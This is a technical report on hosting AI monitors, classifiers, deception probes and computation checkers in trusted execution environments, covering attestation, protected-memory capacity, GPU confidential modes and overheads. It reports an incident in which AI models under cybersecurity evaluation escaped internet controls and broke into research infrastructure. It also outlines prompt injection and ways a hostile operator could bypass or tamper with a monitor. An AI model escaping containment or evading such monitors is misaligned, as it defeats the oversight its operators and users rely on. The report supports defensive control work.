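# Running monitoring and verification code in trusted execution environments beside untrusted AI models

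## What is a trusted execution environment, and why put a monitor in one?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrator. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a TEE by three properties in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023): outsiders cannot view the data in use inside it, cannot add to or alter that data, and cannot add to or alter the code running there. The protected region is called the enclave, and the rest of the server is called the host. The TEEs relevant here also support remote attestation, which lets a distant party find out which code an enclave is running.

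Cloud companies sell TEEs mainly as a way to keep customers' data secret. The same hardware could also let someone run code that watches or checks an AI model on a server whose owner they do not trust.

### The server and the people around it

Suppose a language model runs on a server with a central processor (CPU), one or more graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic, and several layers of software. These layers include the firmware that starts the machine, an operating system and, in most clouds, a hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. An operator has administrator rights over the whole server. The same server also runs trusted code, such as a filter that blocks answers containing instructions for a weapon. The relying party, who may be a user, an auditor or a regulator, is elsewhere and wants assurance that nobody has swapped the filter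 for a program that approves everything.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the commercial version of this arrangement. The model owner, the data owner and the server provider all take part in one computation, and the two owners each want to hide their property from everyone else. An auditor, by contrast, could let the filter's source code be public, as long as nobody can change the running copy. The filter's keys must still stay secret, because an operator who could read its signing key could sign approvals in its name.

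The host may be hostile. A dishonest operator may want to switch off a monitor that costs money or blocks paying customers. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, a malicious administrator of an ordinary server can modify a program before it starts and read or write its memory while it runs. An intruder who breaks out of a neighbouring virtual machine may gain the same powers.

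The model may also act against the server it runs on. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI advises defenders to assume that models may attack the control environment.

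### Isolation and memory encryption

An enclave shares its processor and memory chips with the host, so the hardware has to keep the two apart while both are running. ANSSI describes three steps. The processor reads data from main memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the workload. The workload then operates on the decrypted data, isolated from all other code. Finally, the processor encrypts the results again when they go back to main memory. An administrator who copies the server's memory gets ciphertext, and the keys stay in hardware, where no software can access them, however privileged. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the hardware also disables breakpoints, traces and similar debugging features inside the enclave, because the host could otherwise use them to follow or alter the program.

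The host can still cut the power or refuse to run the enclave, and vendors do not claim to prevent this. A monitor's designer therefore has to make sure the model's answers stop when the monitor stops, because isolation alone does not ensure it. The program's code is also readable before launch, because the processor needs an unencrypted copy to start from, so any secret the program needs must be sent to it after launch.

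The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. ANSSI divides it into a manufacturer's part and a user's part. The manufacturer's part is the processor, the memory controller, the encryption engine and the firmware that the vendor signs. The user's part is the software that runs inside the enclave. With a TEE, the user no longer has to trust the host's operating system or hypervisor, but still has to trust the manufacturer.

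### One attestation, from launch to decision

A remote auditor cannot see whether an enclave exists or what it contains. If a monitor's developers have published its source code, the auditor can compile it and compute a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the program changes. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls such a known-good value a reference value.

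On the server, the host copies the monitor's program into memory and hands it to the TEE. The hardware hashes what it has received and records the hash, which is called the measurement. Nobody needs to trust the host to load the right program, because if the host has altered it, the measurement will not match the expected hash.

The monitor starts, generates a cryptographic key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and requests a report from the hardware. The report contains the measurement, the processor model, the firmware version and the state of the protection, and can also include the monitor's public key. The hardware signs the report with its own key, which the manufacturer has certified. Birkholz and colleagues call the signed report "evidence" and the manufacturer's certificate an "endorsement".

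The report passes through the host, which can withhold it but cannot change it without invalidating the signature. A verifier, which may be the auditor's own software or a separate service, follows the chain of certificates back to the manufacturer's public root. It checks that the firmware includes the latest security patches and compares the measurement with the reference value. To rule out an old report, the verifier can send a random number beforehand and check that the report contains it. After these checks, it issues a result.

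The relying party decides whether to accept the result. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice someone makes about it. An auditor might accept such results in general but refuse those from processors of a certain make or from machines outside a guarded building. If the auditor accepts, it uses the public key in the report to open an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, so the host cannot pose as the monitor. The auditor should send secrets, such as filtering rules that the operator must not see, only after this connection is open.

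The measurement is a hash of the memory contents at launch. In confidential virtual machines and the second version of Intel's SGX, a program can add memory afterwards that no measurement covers. The usual remedy is a chain in which measured code verifies each further component before starting it. ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud offering of confidential virtual machines let a customer audit the whole chain. Providers often withhold the first firmware from review, and verification usually stops once the operating system has started, so it doesn't cover the application, which is the monitor an auditor wants to verify. ANSSI reports a better situation for smaller enclaves, where some cloud offerings give the user full control of the code.

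Even a complete attestation chain only identifies the code, so a filter that misses half of what it should catch will still pass attestation.

### Process enclaves, confidential VMs and confidential GPUs

A process enclave holds part or all of one program. Intel SGX is the standard example. The developer splits an application in two, puts the sensitive part in the enclave, and leaves the rest outside, where it communicates with the operating system through narrow, predefined channels. The user has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the code in the enclave, which can be short enough to review. Splitting a program takes a lot of work, so many developers instead use a "library OS", a compatibility layer that lets a whole application run in the enclave unchanged. ANSSI observes that this removes the advantage of having little code to trust, and that the layer is often not verified.

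A confidential VM, as in Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, holds an entire virtual machine. The hardware encrypts each machine's memory under its own key. Existing applications run without source code changes, but the user must trust a complete guest operating system as well as the processor. Cloud providers also tend to supply the firmware that boots the machine and the virtual security chip that records its later boot stages, so users often have to trust the provider's code inside the enclave, even if they wanted to avoid trusting the provider.

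A confidential GPU extends protection to the processor that runs the model. NVIDIA introduced the feature with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU also needs a TEE on the CPU, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains. The two exchange encrypted commands and data through a staging area in memory, and these transfers account for much of the slowdown. The H100 does not encrypt its own high-bandwidth memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a server where the relying party checks a report for the confidential VM together with one for the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after that check succeeds.

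Anyone relying on this arrangement has to trust NVIDIA as well as the CPU's manufacturer and all the software in the confidential VM. Outsiders can inspect little of NVIDIA's part of the system. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the system, NVIDIA has open-sourced some components, including kernel modules and attestation tools, but most of the rest is embedded in the GPU or distributed only as binaries.

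On many servers, the GPU lacks this mode or the operator leaves it off. The host then has full control over the running model, and an enclave on the CPU receives only what the host passes to it.

### What the model computes

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's weights are numbers set during training. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the largest current models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. To process a token, the model passes a list of numbers through a stack of layers, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. Most of the computation is multiplying activations by large matrices of weights.

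Each layer also contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The model computes a query for the current token and compares it with a key for each token so far. It then takes an average of the tokens' values, weighted by how well the keys matched. (Queries, keys and values are all lists of numbers computed from activations, and these keys have nothing to do with cryptography.)

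A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, using a few large matrix products. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, with a full pass through the layers for each token, so it computes a long series of small matrix products. The server stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows with the length of the text. The difference between the phases affects the overhead of every design that moves data between a GPU and an enclave.

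### Monitoring and checking

A monitor checks what a model takes in, puts out or does, and can block it. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents, which are models that run programs and use the network on a person's behalf. It is meant to stop prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and the monitor checks every change to the user's files and every network request before it leaves that machine. The monitor decides most cases using a written policy. When the policy doesn't settle a case, the monitor holds the action back but lets the agent continue as if it had happened. A language model or a person who can see what happened next then makes the final decision.

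On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, the monitor reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without the monitor. A stricter version that refused every action the policy could not confirm as safe completed only 42.7%. The monitor added about two milliseconds per operation. KAIROS does not use a TEE, and its threat model assumes the host is trusted, so these results measure how well the monitor evaluates an agent's actions when the machine's operator does not tamper with the monitor.

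A checker tests whether a claimed computation took place. Suppose a company sells access to a large model but secretly answers some requests with a cheaper one. A monitor would pass these answers if they were harmless. A checker in an enclave could take a matrix product returned by the GPU and test it against the large model's weights using a Freivalds check. It would multiply both sides by a random list of numbers and compare the results, which takes far less computation than repeating the matrix multiplication.

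A monitor makes a judgement about a text and can be wrong, whereas checking whether the text came from the model under audit has a right answer, at least in exact arithmetic. An auditor may well need both, since approving a text means little if another source produced it.

### Three demands on a reference monitor

The standard for such code is much older than TEEs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel that the United States Air Force had asked how people with different clearances could safely share one computer. The panel assumed a malicious user who could write and run programs of his own. Its answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use a file, program or device with a list of what the user may do. The panel made three demands of it:

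1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it. Later writers call this complete mediation.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these demands to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the system suspended that control whenever it did work on the user's behalf, which violated the second demand. If the whole operating system was counted as the monitor, it was too large to meet the third demand, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The panel doubted that testing by attack could replace analysis, because the system's security is still unknown when a team of attackers finds nothing.

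A TEE meets the first demand if its hardware resists attack. This condition matters more here than it did in 1972, when Anderson also assumed working hardware and adequate physical security. The Air Force guarded its own machine rooms, but an untrusted operator may own the building that houses the TEE. Vendors don't promise that their TEEs will resist physical attacks. ANSSI goes further and judges that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It still values TEEs as an additional layer of defence. Nothing else in commercial hardware protects a program from its administrator.

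The second demand, that the monitor be unavoidable, depends on the path data takes through the server, which a TEE does not control. The host carries the model's inputs and outputs, and it can send an answer out without showing it to the enclave. In KAIROS, the monitor is on the agent's only outbound path, which works because the host is honest. If the host is dishonest, the designer needs another way to make the monitor unavoidable, such as having recipients reject any answer that lacks the enclave's signature.

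A TEE also doesn't make a monitor small. A process enclave can hold a short program, but a confidential VM includes a guest operating system many times the size of the one Anderson thought too large to certify. Using a language model as the judge adds another problem, because nobody can analyse billions of weights in the way the panel had in mind. Hempel and colleagues therefore keep the judging model outside the trusted computing base and use it only for actions that the written policy defers.

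## How large a monitor fits in protected memory?

The first processors with Intel SGX reserved 128 MB of memory for all the enclaves on a machine, and the hardware's own bookkeeping took up part of it. Intel calls the space left for programs the enclave page cache (EPC). *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX* (Kumar, Panda and Sarangi, 2022) puts its size at 92 MB, and *VAULT* (Taassori, Shafiee and Balasubramonian, 2018) puts it at 96 MB. A filter with a long list of forbidden phrases fitted into it easily, but a language model with billions of weights did not.

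### Paging on early SGX processors

An enclave could be larger than the EPC, but the processor then had to keep part of it in ordinary memory and swap 4 KB pages in and out, a process called paging.

When the program needs a page that is outside the EPC and the EPC is full, the processor interrupts the program, and the operating system, which manages memory even for enclaves, picks a page to evict. As Taassori and colleagues describe, the processor decrypts that page, gives it a counter value and encrypts it again using the counter and the enclave's key. It also computes an authentication code, a short tag that nobody can forge without the key, and records the page in a tree of such tags. The processor then checks the needed page against the tree, decrypts it and places it in the EPC, and the program continues.

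The counter and the tree prevent replay, in which the host returns an old page whose tag is still valid. Without them, an operator could give a monitor last month's rules or a log from before an incident.

With all this work, a page swap took about 40,000 processor cycles, compared with 200 for reading data already in the EPC. In simulations by Taassori and colleagues, programs that used a lot of memory ran 5.55 times slower on average than without protection. Kumar and colleagues measured a sudden hundredfold rise in evictions once a program outgrew the EPC. Failed lookups in the processor's small store of recent address translations rose 91-fold.

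*Secure Content-Based Routing Using Intel Software Guard Extensions* (2017) reports an early test of a program that stores subscriptions and forwards the messages that match them, much like a monitor's rule engine. Paging began when the program's memory use passed 90 MB. At 213 MB, adding a subscription took 18 times longer inside the enclave than outside.

Paging was far too slow for a language model. An 8-billion-weight model at 2 bytes per weight occupies 16 GB, or about 3.9 million pages, and it reads all of them for every token it generates. At 40,000 cycles per page and 3 billion cycles per second, paging would take 52 seconds per token.

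The protection against replay also helped keep the EPC small. Memory inside the EPC had its own tree, and the tags, the tree and other records filled 32 of the 128 MB. A larger protected region needs a deeper tree, which the processor has to climb whenever it fetches data it hasn't recently checked. Taassori and colleagues calculated that a simple tree over 16 GB would have ten levels. They also simulated an EPC as large as the whole memory, using SGX's existing tree. This avoided paging, but programs still ran 1.71 times slower than without protection, and the records used a quarter of the memory.

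### Current capacities

Intel removed the limit by dropping the tree. According to Intel, Xeon server processors before the third generation of the Scalable line had at most 256 MB of EPC, while third-generation models offer up to 512 GB per socket, or 1 TB with two sockets. Depending on the model, fourth-generation processors have 512 or 128 GB, and fifth-generation ones have 512, 128 or 64 GB. Xeon 6 processors have 512 GB per socket. The server's firmware settings also affect the size.

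In place of the tree, the memory controller uses AES-XTS encryption, which depends on the data's address and needs no stored counters. Some processors can add an integrity code of under 30 bits to each line of memory. According to a technical paper by Intel (2026), the code is computed from the encrypted data, a value derived from the address, some status bits and a secret key. The paper lists no counter among these inputs, so an old line would pass the check if someone restored it along with its old code. The processor's access controls stop the host's software from doing this, but they don't apply to a device attached to the memory chips. This design gave Intel a several-thousandfold increase in capacity, with less protection against physical attack.

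In *Benchmarking Intel SGX for ML Workloads*, Lutsch, Singh and colleagues note that earlier projects had to fit neural networks into 90 MB of active memory, and found that the larger EPC in the second version of SGX removes this limit. Adding memory to a running enclave is still slow. *Adaptive and Efficient Dynamic Memory Management for Hardware Enclaves* (2025) gives about 30 microseconds for each new page, compared with 8 for an ordinary program. Adding 16 GB one page at a time would therefore take almost two minutes, so a large monitor should allocate its memory before it starts work.

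Intel TDX has no separate EPC. The memory controller can encrypt any page of ordinary memory under one of a fixed number of keys, and Intel sets aside a range of those keys for TDX. The number of keys limits how many confidential VMs can run at once, while the size of each depends mainly on the server's memory. For *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and colleagues rented an AMD SEV-SNP confidential VM with 320 GiB of memory from Microsoft's Azure cloud. That is the size of a rented VM, so it is only a lower bound on what the hardware can protect.

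The H100, a confidential GPU, has 80 or 94 GB of memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid) reports 183 GB usable on the newer B200, with a fixed 700 MB reserved for confidential mode. The B300 has a nominal 288 GB. According to NVIDIA, up to eight GPUs can work together in confidential mode over encrypted links on B200 and B300 servers.

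### What a monitor needs

The table compares how much memory some typical parts of a monitor need with these capacities. The number of log entries and the number and size of the rules are illustrative.

| Part of a monitor | Memory | Early SGX (92 MB usable) | Current Xeon SGX (64–512 GB per socket) | Confidential VM (320 GiB example) | Confidential GPU (80–288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash-chained log | 32-byte hash + 64 waiting entries × 256 bytes = 16 KB | Fits | Fits | Fits | Belongs on the CPU |
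| Rule engine | 10,000 rules × 500 bytes = 5 MB | Fits | Fits | Fits | Belongs on the CPU |
| Linear probe | 4,096 weights × 4 bytes = 16 KB | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 8-billion-weight classifier, 1 byte per weight | 8 billion × 1 byte = 8 GB | 87 times too large | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 8-billion-weight classifier, 2 bytes per weight | 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB | 174 times too large | Fits | Fits | Fits |

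In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain from there on. The enclave needs to keep only the latest hash and a few entries that it hasn't yet written out. The rest can stay on the host's disk because the host can't change them unnoticed, although it can delete them.

A linear probe checks a model's activations for signs of some property, such as deception. It multiplies each number in one activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, so an activation 4,096 numbers wide needs 4,096 weights. The classifier is a language model that reads a conversation and judges whether it breaks a policy.

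The classifier also needs a key-value cache for the text it reads. A model with 32 layers that stores 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values in each layer, at 2 bytes per number, needs 32 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 131 KB, per token. A conversation of 8,000 tokens therefore needs about 1 GB. If the model reads 64 such conversations at once, their caches take 67 GB, four times as much as the weights. The caches alone exceed the smallest current EPC, and with the weights they exceed the memory of an 80 GB H100.

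### Whole language models in CPU enclaves

Chrapek and colleagues measured how fast a model runs once it fits in protected memory. They ran Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model family, entirely inside SGX and TDX, using the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on two Intel servers with two processors each. In SGX the model ran on Gramine, an open-source library OS, and in TDX it ran in a virtual machine with ordinary Linux. The baseline was the same software on the bare server. Intel supplied hardware and supported the project.

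On one processor, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128, SGX added 4.8–6.2% overhead in throughput (tokens per second) and latency (the wait for the next token), while TDX added 5.5–10.7%. Every setup stayed well under 200 milliseconds per token, the paper's rough estimate of human reading speed. Five other models, including Llama 3 8B, had overheads of 3.1–13.1%. These models have 6 to 8 billion weights, a common size for guardrail classifiers.

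Memory encryption accounts for much of the slowdown. When the researchers timed each part of the model under TDX, the largest overheads were in attention and one of the large matrix steps, both of which move a lot of data between memory and processor. Address translation also slows TDX, because a virtual machine's memory addresses need a second translation into the server's real ones. An ordinary virtual machine without encryption was 1.8–5.4% slower than the bare server. TDX also used 2 MB memory blocks even when 1 GB blocks were requested, and smaller blocks require more translations. They slowed an ordinary virtual machine by 3.2–5.2%.

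Spreading the model over both processors slowed it much more, with overheads of 12–24% under TDX and up to 230% under SGX. The link between the processors encrypts all traffic, but data placement was the bigger problem for SGX. Each processor reaches its own memory faster than the other's, so operating systems normally try to keep data near the processor that uses it. SGX presented all the memory as a single pool, so the system could put all the data in one processor's memory. The researchers' placement instructions also had no effect under TDX. The 70-billion-weight model was too large for one processor's memory, so it had to run across both, and it missed the 200-millisecond target.

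Recent Intel server processors include Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), instructions for multiplying blocks of a matrix in hardware. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier work in which AMX made language models two to six times faster. In their own tests, AMX also reduced TDX's overhead, by up to 30% for latency and 2% for throughput. They measured the latency gain on two processors and attribute it to less traffic between the processors.

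Larger batches also reduce the overhead, because the processor can decrypt a weight once and use it for every conversation in the batch, doing more arithmetic for each byte it reads. With 1-byte weights, TDX's throughput overhead fell from 9–11% to 6% or less at a batch size of 64. Longer prompts also reduced the overhead, up to about 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, the key-value cache outgrew the processor's fast on-chip memory and the overhead rose again.

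### Confidential GPUs

Chrapek and colleagues ran the same 7-billion-weight model on a rented H100. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 4.4–7.5%, with smaller losses at larger batches and longer inputs. The GPU was far faster than the CPUs, but at a batch size of one, tokens from the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much as those from a CPU using TDX. The two cost the same at a batch size of 128. A monitor that judges one conversation at a time could therefore be cheaper to run on a CPU.

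Later measurements vary much more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two other models on an H100. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested the B200. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Yin and Wang of Phala, another company in the field, tested the B300 and the cheaper RTX Pro 6000, both from the Blackwell generation.

| GPU | What it served | Throughput lost | Source |
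|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4.4–7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100 | Mistral-7B | 17.7% | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
| H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.1% | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
| B200, tuned software | Several models, on 1 to 8 GPUs | Under 1% to about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, standard software | One model on one GPU | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
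| RTX Pro 6000 | vLLM, a common serving program | About 10% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Several workloads | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |

In confidential mode, copies between the CPU and the GPU dropped to about a fifth of their normal speed. A large matrix multiplication on the B300 still ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, so the GPU's arithmetic isn't the cause of the slowdown. A faster GPU finishes its arithmetic sooner, so the same communication delay takes up a larger share of the total time. Yin and Wang think this is why the B300 loses more than the RTX Pro 6000. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

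Commands to the GPU are also slower. Asad and Grunseid found that starting one operation took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 microseconds without it. They then built a test program that imitates a model writing one token, which takes about 181 such operations. The program took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode when it sent the operations one by one, but only 4% longer when it recorded the whole sequence in advance and started it with a single command. Much of the gap between the best and worst rows of the table therefore comes from software, and the good results fit NVIDIA's claim of up to 98% of normal speed. An operator who runs standard software unchanged may still lose a third of normal speed.

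Hardware support for direct transfers between a confidential VM and a device could further reduce the overhead of moving data. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-IO are designed to provide this, but *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that NVIDIA does not yet support either for its confidential GPUs.

A classifier may read a long conversation and write only a one-word verdict. Asad and Grunseid found high performance penalties for this kind of work when a model was split across several GPUs, because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while processing a prompt. A classifier with 8 billion weights fits on one GPU and avoids that penalty.

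Loading also adds a delay at every restart. In Yin and Wang's tests, the standard loader took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-weight model in confidential mode, while a version that opened several secure channels at once took 8.4 seconds.

### Speed and trusted code as limits

Current hardware has enough memory for every monitor in the table above. Capacity can still be a problem with large batches, or when the judge is as large as the biggest models it might monitor. A judge with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each needs 2 TB, twice the largest EPC.

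Speed is the more common obstacle for a classifier on a CPU. When a model writes text for one conversation, it has to read all its weights for each token, so memory speed limits how quickly it can respond. Each processor in Chrapek and colleagues' servers has eight memory channels, each moving 8 bytes up to 4.8 billion times a second, for a total of about 307 GB per second. Reading 16 GB of weights therefore takes at least 52 milliseconds. The B300 GPU read its memory at 2,879 GB per second in confidential mode, so the same read takes 5.6 milliseconds. If the classifier writes 200 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, the CPU needs more than ten seconds and the GPU about one. Most of that difference is the ordinary gap between a CPU and a GPU, since the enclave slows a single CPU by only 5–11%.

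A probe avoids this problem because it does only about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for the classifier. Rules and logs also need little computation. For all of these, getting data into the enclave may well take more resources than processing it there.

The amount of code that must be trusted is a separate limit, and extra memory has not relaxed it. In the tests by Chrapek and colleagues, even the SGX enclave held Gramine, Python and a large machine-learning library along with the model. That is far too much code for the complete analysis that Anderson's panel required.

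Trust in a GPU also depends on how it protects its memory. Chrapek and colleagues claim that Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory, but they could not yet rent one in confidential mode. Yin and Wang, relying on an earlier security analysis, write that access controls protect the memory, which is not encrypted. Until NVIDIA clarifies this, an auditor who worries about physical attacks should assume the memory is unencrypted. If the monitor needs several B300s, the host also runs the software that controls the links between them. Yin and Wang found that attestation does not yet cover that software or its settings.

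A designer can avoid most of this by keeping the monitor small. A probe, a rule engine and a log could share one process enclave with no library OS, and a reviewer could read all of the code. Now that protected memory is plentiful, a confidential VM is the easier choice, but its guest operating system would add too much code for a reviewer to read in full.

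## What does crossing the boundary cost, and what does batching recover?

A linear probe does very little arithmetic, but it needs an activation for every token it checks. Each transfer of control or data between the enclave and the host or GPU is a boundary crossing, and each crossing has some overhead that doesn't depend on how much data it carries. Batching spreads this fixed overhead over many items. How much this helps depends on the type of enclave, because calling into an SGX enclave involves quite different work from copying data from a confidential VM to a GPU.

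### A call into an SGX enclave and back

To have a monitor in an SGX enclave judge some text, a server program on the host saves its registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, and executes an instruction that enters the enclave at an address the developer chose in advance. *SGX Switchless Calls Made Configless* (Yuhala, Paper and colleagues, 2023) explains that this instruction performs many checks and has to synchronise the processor's cores. The monitor then copies the text into protected memory so that the host can't replace it while the monitor is judging it.

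When the monitor finishes, it clears its registers so that they don't reveal secrets, then executes an exit instruction. The processor flushes its caches, which hold recently used data, and discards the stored address translations for the enclave's memory, so the next call starts without either. Kumar and colleagues explain that each time the processor looks up a page of protected memory again, it must also confirm that the page belongs to this enclave and sits at the address for which the enclave allocated it.

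Code in an enclave can't make requests to the operating system directly. To write its log to disk or send a message, a monitor has to leave the enclave, let the host do the work and come back in. A call into the enclave is an ecall, and a call out of it is an ocall.

Yuhala and colleagues cite a figure of up to 14,000 processor cycles for such a switch, about 56 times as many as an ordinary request to the operating system takes. On their own machine, a 3.8 GHz Xeon with the first version of SGX, they measured about 13,500 cycles, or 3.6 microseconds. Kumar and colleagues give 17,000 cycles for an ecall, citing the HotCalls paper by Weisse and colleagues. All of these measurements were made on older processors.

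Later papers report similar times, so a few microseconds is still a fair estimate for SGX. *The Road to Trust* (2024) reports 4.1 microseconds for an ecall and 3.5 for an ocall. *Fides* (2025), a paper on how distributed servers reach agreement, reports 10.46 microseconds for an ecall that does nothing. The same call took 7.62 microseconds in a simulation mode without the hardware protection, so about 3 microseconds came from the hardware and the rest from software.

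Security patches have slowed calls into the enclave (ecalls), and an auditor who insists on the latest patches has to accept the slowdown. Svenningsson, Paladi and Vahidi (2021), in *Speeding up enclave transitions for IO-intensive applications*, compared successive versions of Intel's microcode, the updatable low-level code inside the processor. Over those versions, ecall time rose by 111% with warm caches and 58% with cold ones.

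These figures don't apply to TDX, because a monitor in a confidential VM can share the VM with the program that calls it. Their messages then never leave protected memory, but the monitor's security depends on the guest operating system. *The Road to Trust* describes how to avoid this dependence on AMD processors by building SGX-style enclaves inside a confidential VM, using privilege levels that the hardware enforces. An ecall there took 12 microseconds, about three times as long as in SGX. Switching between privilege levels and back took more than half of that time, and code that the developers had not yet optimised took some of the rest. Each call would take a few microseconds longer, but an auditor would not have to review the guest operating system.

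### Calls that don't switch

HotCalls avoids the switch by keeping a thread permanently inside the enclave. The host program locks an area of ordinary shared memory, writes which function to run and with what data, and releases the lock. The enclave thread, called a worker, checks this area in an endless loop. When it finds a request, it runs the function and writes the result back. Intel's development kit offers the same mechanism as "switchless calls", which also work in the other direction, with a worker on the host handling requests from the enclave.

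Svenningsson and colleagues cite 600 cycles for a HotCall with warm caches and 1,400 with cold ones. In their own version, switchless calls were about 20 times faster than ecalls with warm caches and 19 times faster with cold ones. Microcode updates hardly affected the switchless calls.

The price is processor time. A worker with nothing to do still occupies its core, and while it is busy, the thread that called it usually waits in a loop of its own. Yuhala and colleagues therefore count the waste like this:

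wasted cycles = (ordinary calls × cycles per switch) + (workers × cycles elapsed)

On a 3.8 GHz machine, a worker uses 3.8 billion cycles a second, enough for about 280,000 ordinary calls. A monitor that receives fewer requests per second than that gets faster replies from a worker than through ordinary calls, but uses more processor time overall.

Long checks gain little from a worker, because the switch takes up only a small part of their running time. Yuhala and colleagues timed 100,000 ocalls, three-quarters of them to an empty function and the rest to a slower one. The run took 0.9 seconds when only the empty calls were switchless, 1.0 when none were, 1.3 when all were, and 1.6 when only the slow calls were. A worker may therefore be worthwhile for a rule engine that decides in a microsecond or two, but not for a classifier that takes a second per verdict.

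By default, a caller in Intel's version may wait up to 2.8 million cycles for a free worker before it falls back to an ordinary call, about 200 times as long as the switch itself takes. Yuhala and colleagues built a replacement that falls back immediately if no worker is free and adjusts the number of workers as the load changes. The code that makes this adjustment runs on the host, so a hostile operator could use it to deprive a monitor of workers, but not to read or alter the enclave's contents.

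### Merging and batching calls

A switchless call still handles only one function at a time. SGX-Bundler, a library by Svenningsson and colleagues, lets the host send a plan of work in one request. The plan can run several functions in order, apply a function to every item in a list, and branch on earlier results. A monitor could use it to receive 64 pieces of text, check each against the rules, add the verdicts to the log and return them together.

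In tests, merging the calls in plans of up to 50 different functions cut the total time substantially. For lists of up to 50 items, the library's batching feature applied a function about 14 times faster than a loop did. With up to 20 functions applied to each of 20 items, it was about 6.4 times faster. These ratios come from small benchmarks and would shrink for a monitor that spends longer on each item. Moving a branch into the enclave helped when its condition was true, but a single branch with a false condition ran faster when the host program evaluated it.

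SGX-Bundler can also keep frequently used results in ordinary memory, where the host reads them without calling the enclave. Reading a stored result was 20 to 24 times faster than fetching it from the enclave. The enclave periodically checks the stored results against a hash it keeps, so it detects tampering only at the next check. The feature is therefore unsuitable for verdicts, since an operator could change "block" to "allow" and use the altered answer in the meantime. It would be safer for public information such as the version number of the current rules.

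### From a confidential VM to a GPU

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that a confidential VM and a GPU need the staging area between them because the GPU can't read the VM's private memory. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the path data takes when a checker uses an untrusted GPU. The CPU copies the data from private memory to memory that the VM shares with the outside. The data then moves over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices, into the GPU's memory. Results come back the same way, and the checker copies them into private memory before testing them.

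On an ordinary server, a program can "pin" a block of memory so that the operating system won't move it. The GPU then fetches the data itself while the CPU does something else. The program in Chen and colleagues' TDX machine could not pin the shared memory for the GPU. They cite an early result from a work-in-progress paper, *Towards GPU Passthrough in Intel TDX* by Sato, Uranami and colleagues, that transfers from unpinned memory reach only 50–75% of the pinned speed. Sato and colleagues also report that TDX, unlike AMD SEV-SNP, can't yet give a VM direct use of older GPUs that have no confidential mode, which would limit a design meant for any GPU.

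In Chen and colleagues' tests, one CPU thread copied data between private and shared memory at up to 32 GB per second, and the link to the GPU carried about 15 GB per second. If the two copies run one after the other, the combined speed is about 10 GB per second. The copies can also overlap, and Chen and colleagues divided the work into pieces so that the CPU could copy or check one piece while the GPU computed another. Each piece adds scheduling work, so short prompts ran best with a few large pieces, while longer prompts ran best with more pieces.

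Planned hardware support for direct transfers, such as TDX Connect, would remove the staging area only for a device the VM trusts, so a checker that treats the GPU as hostile would still need the staging area.

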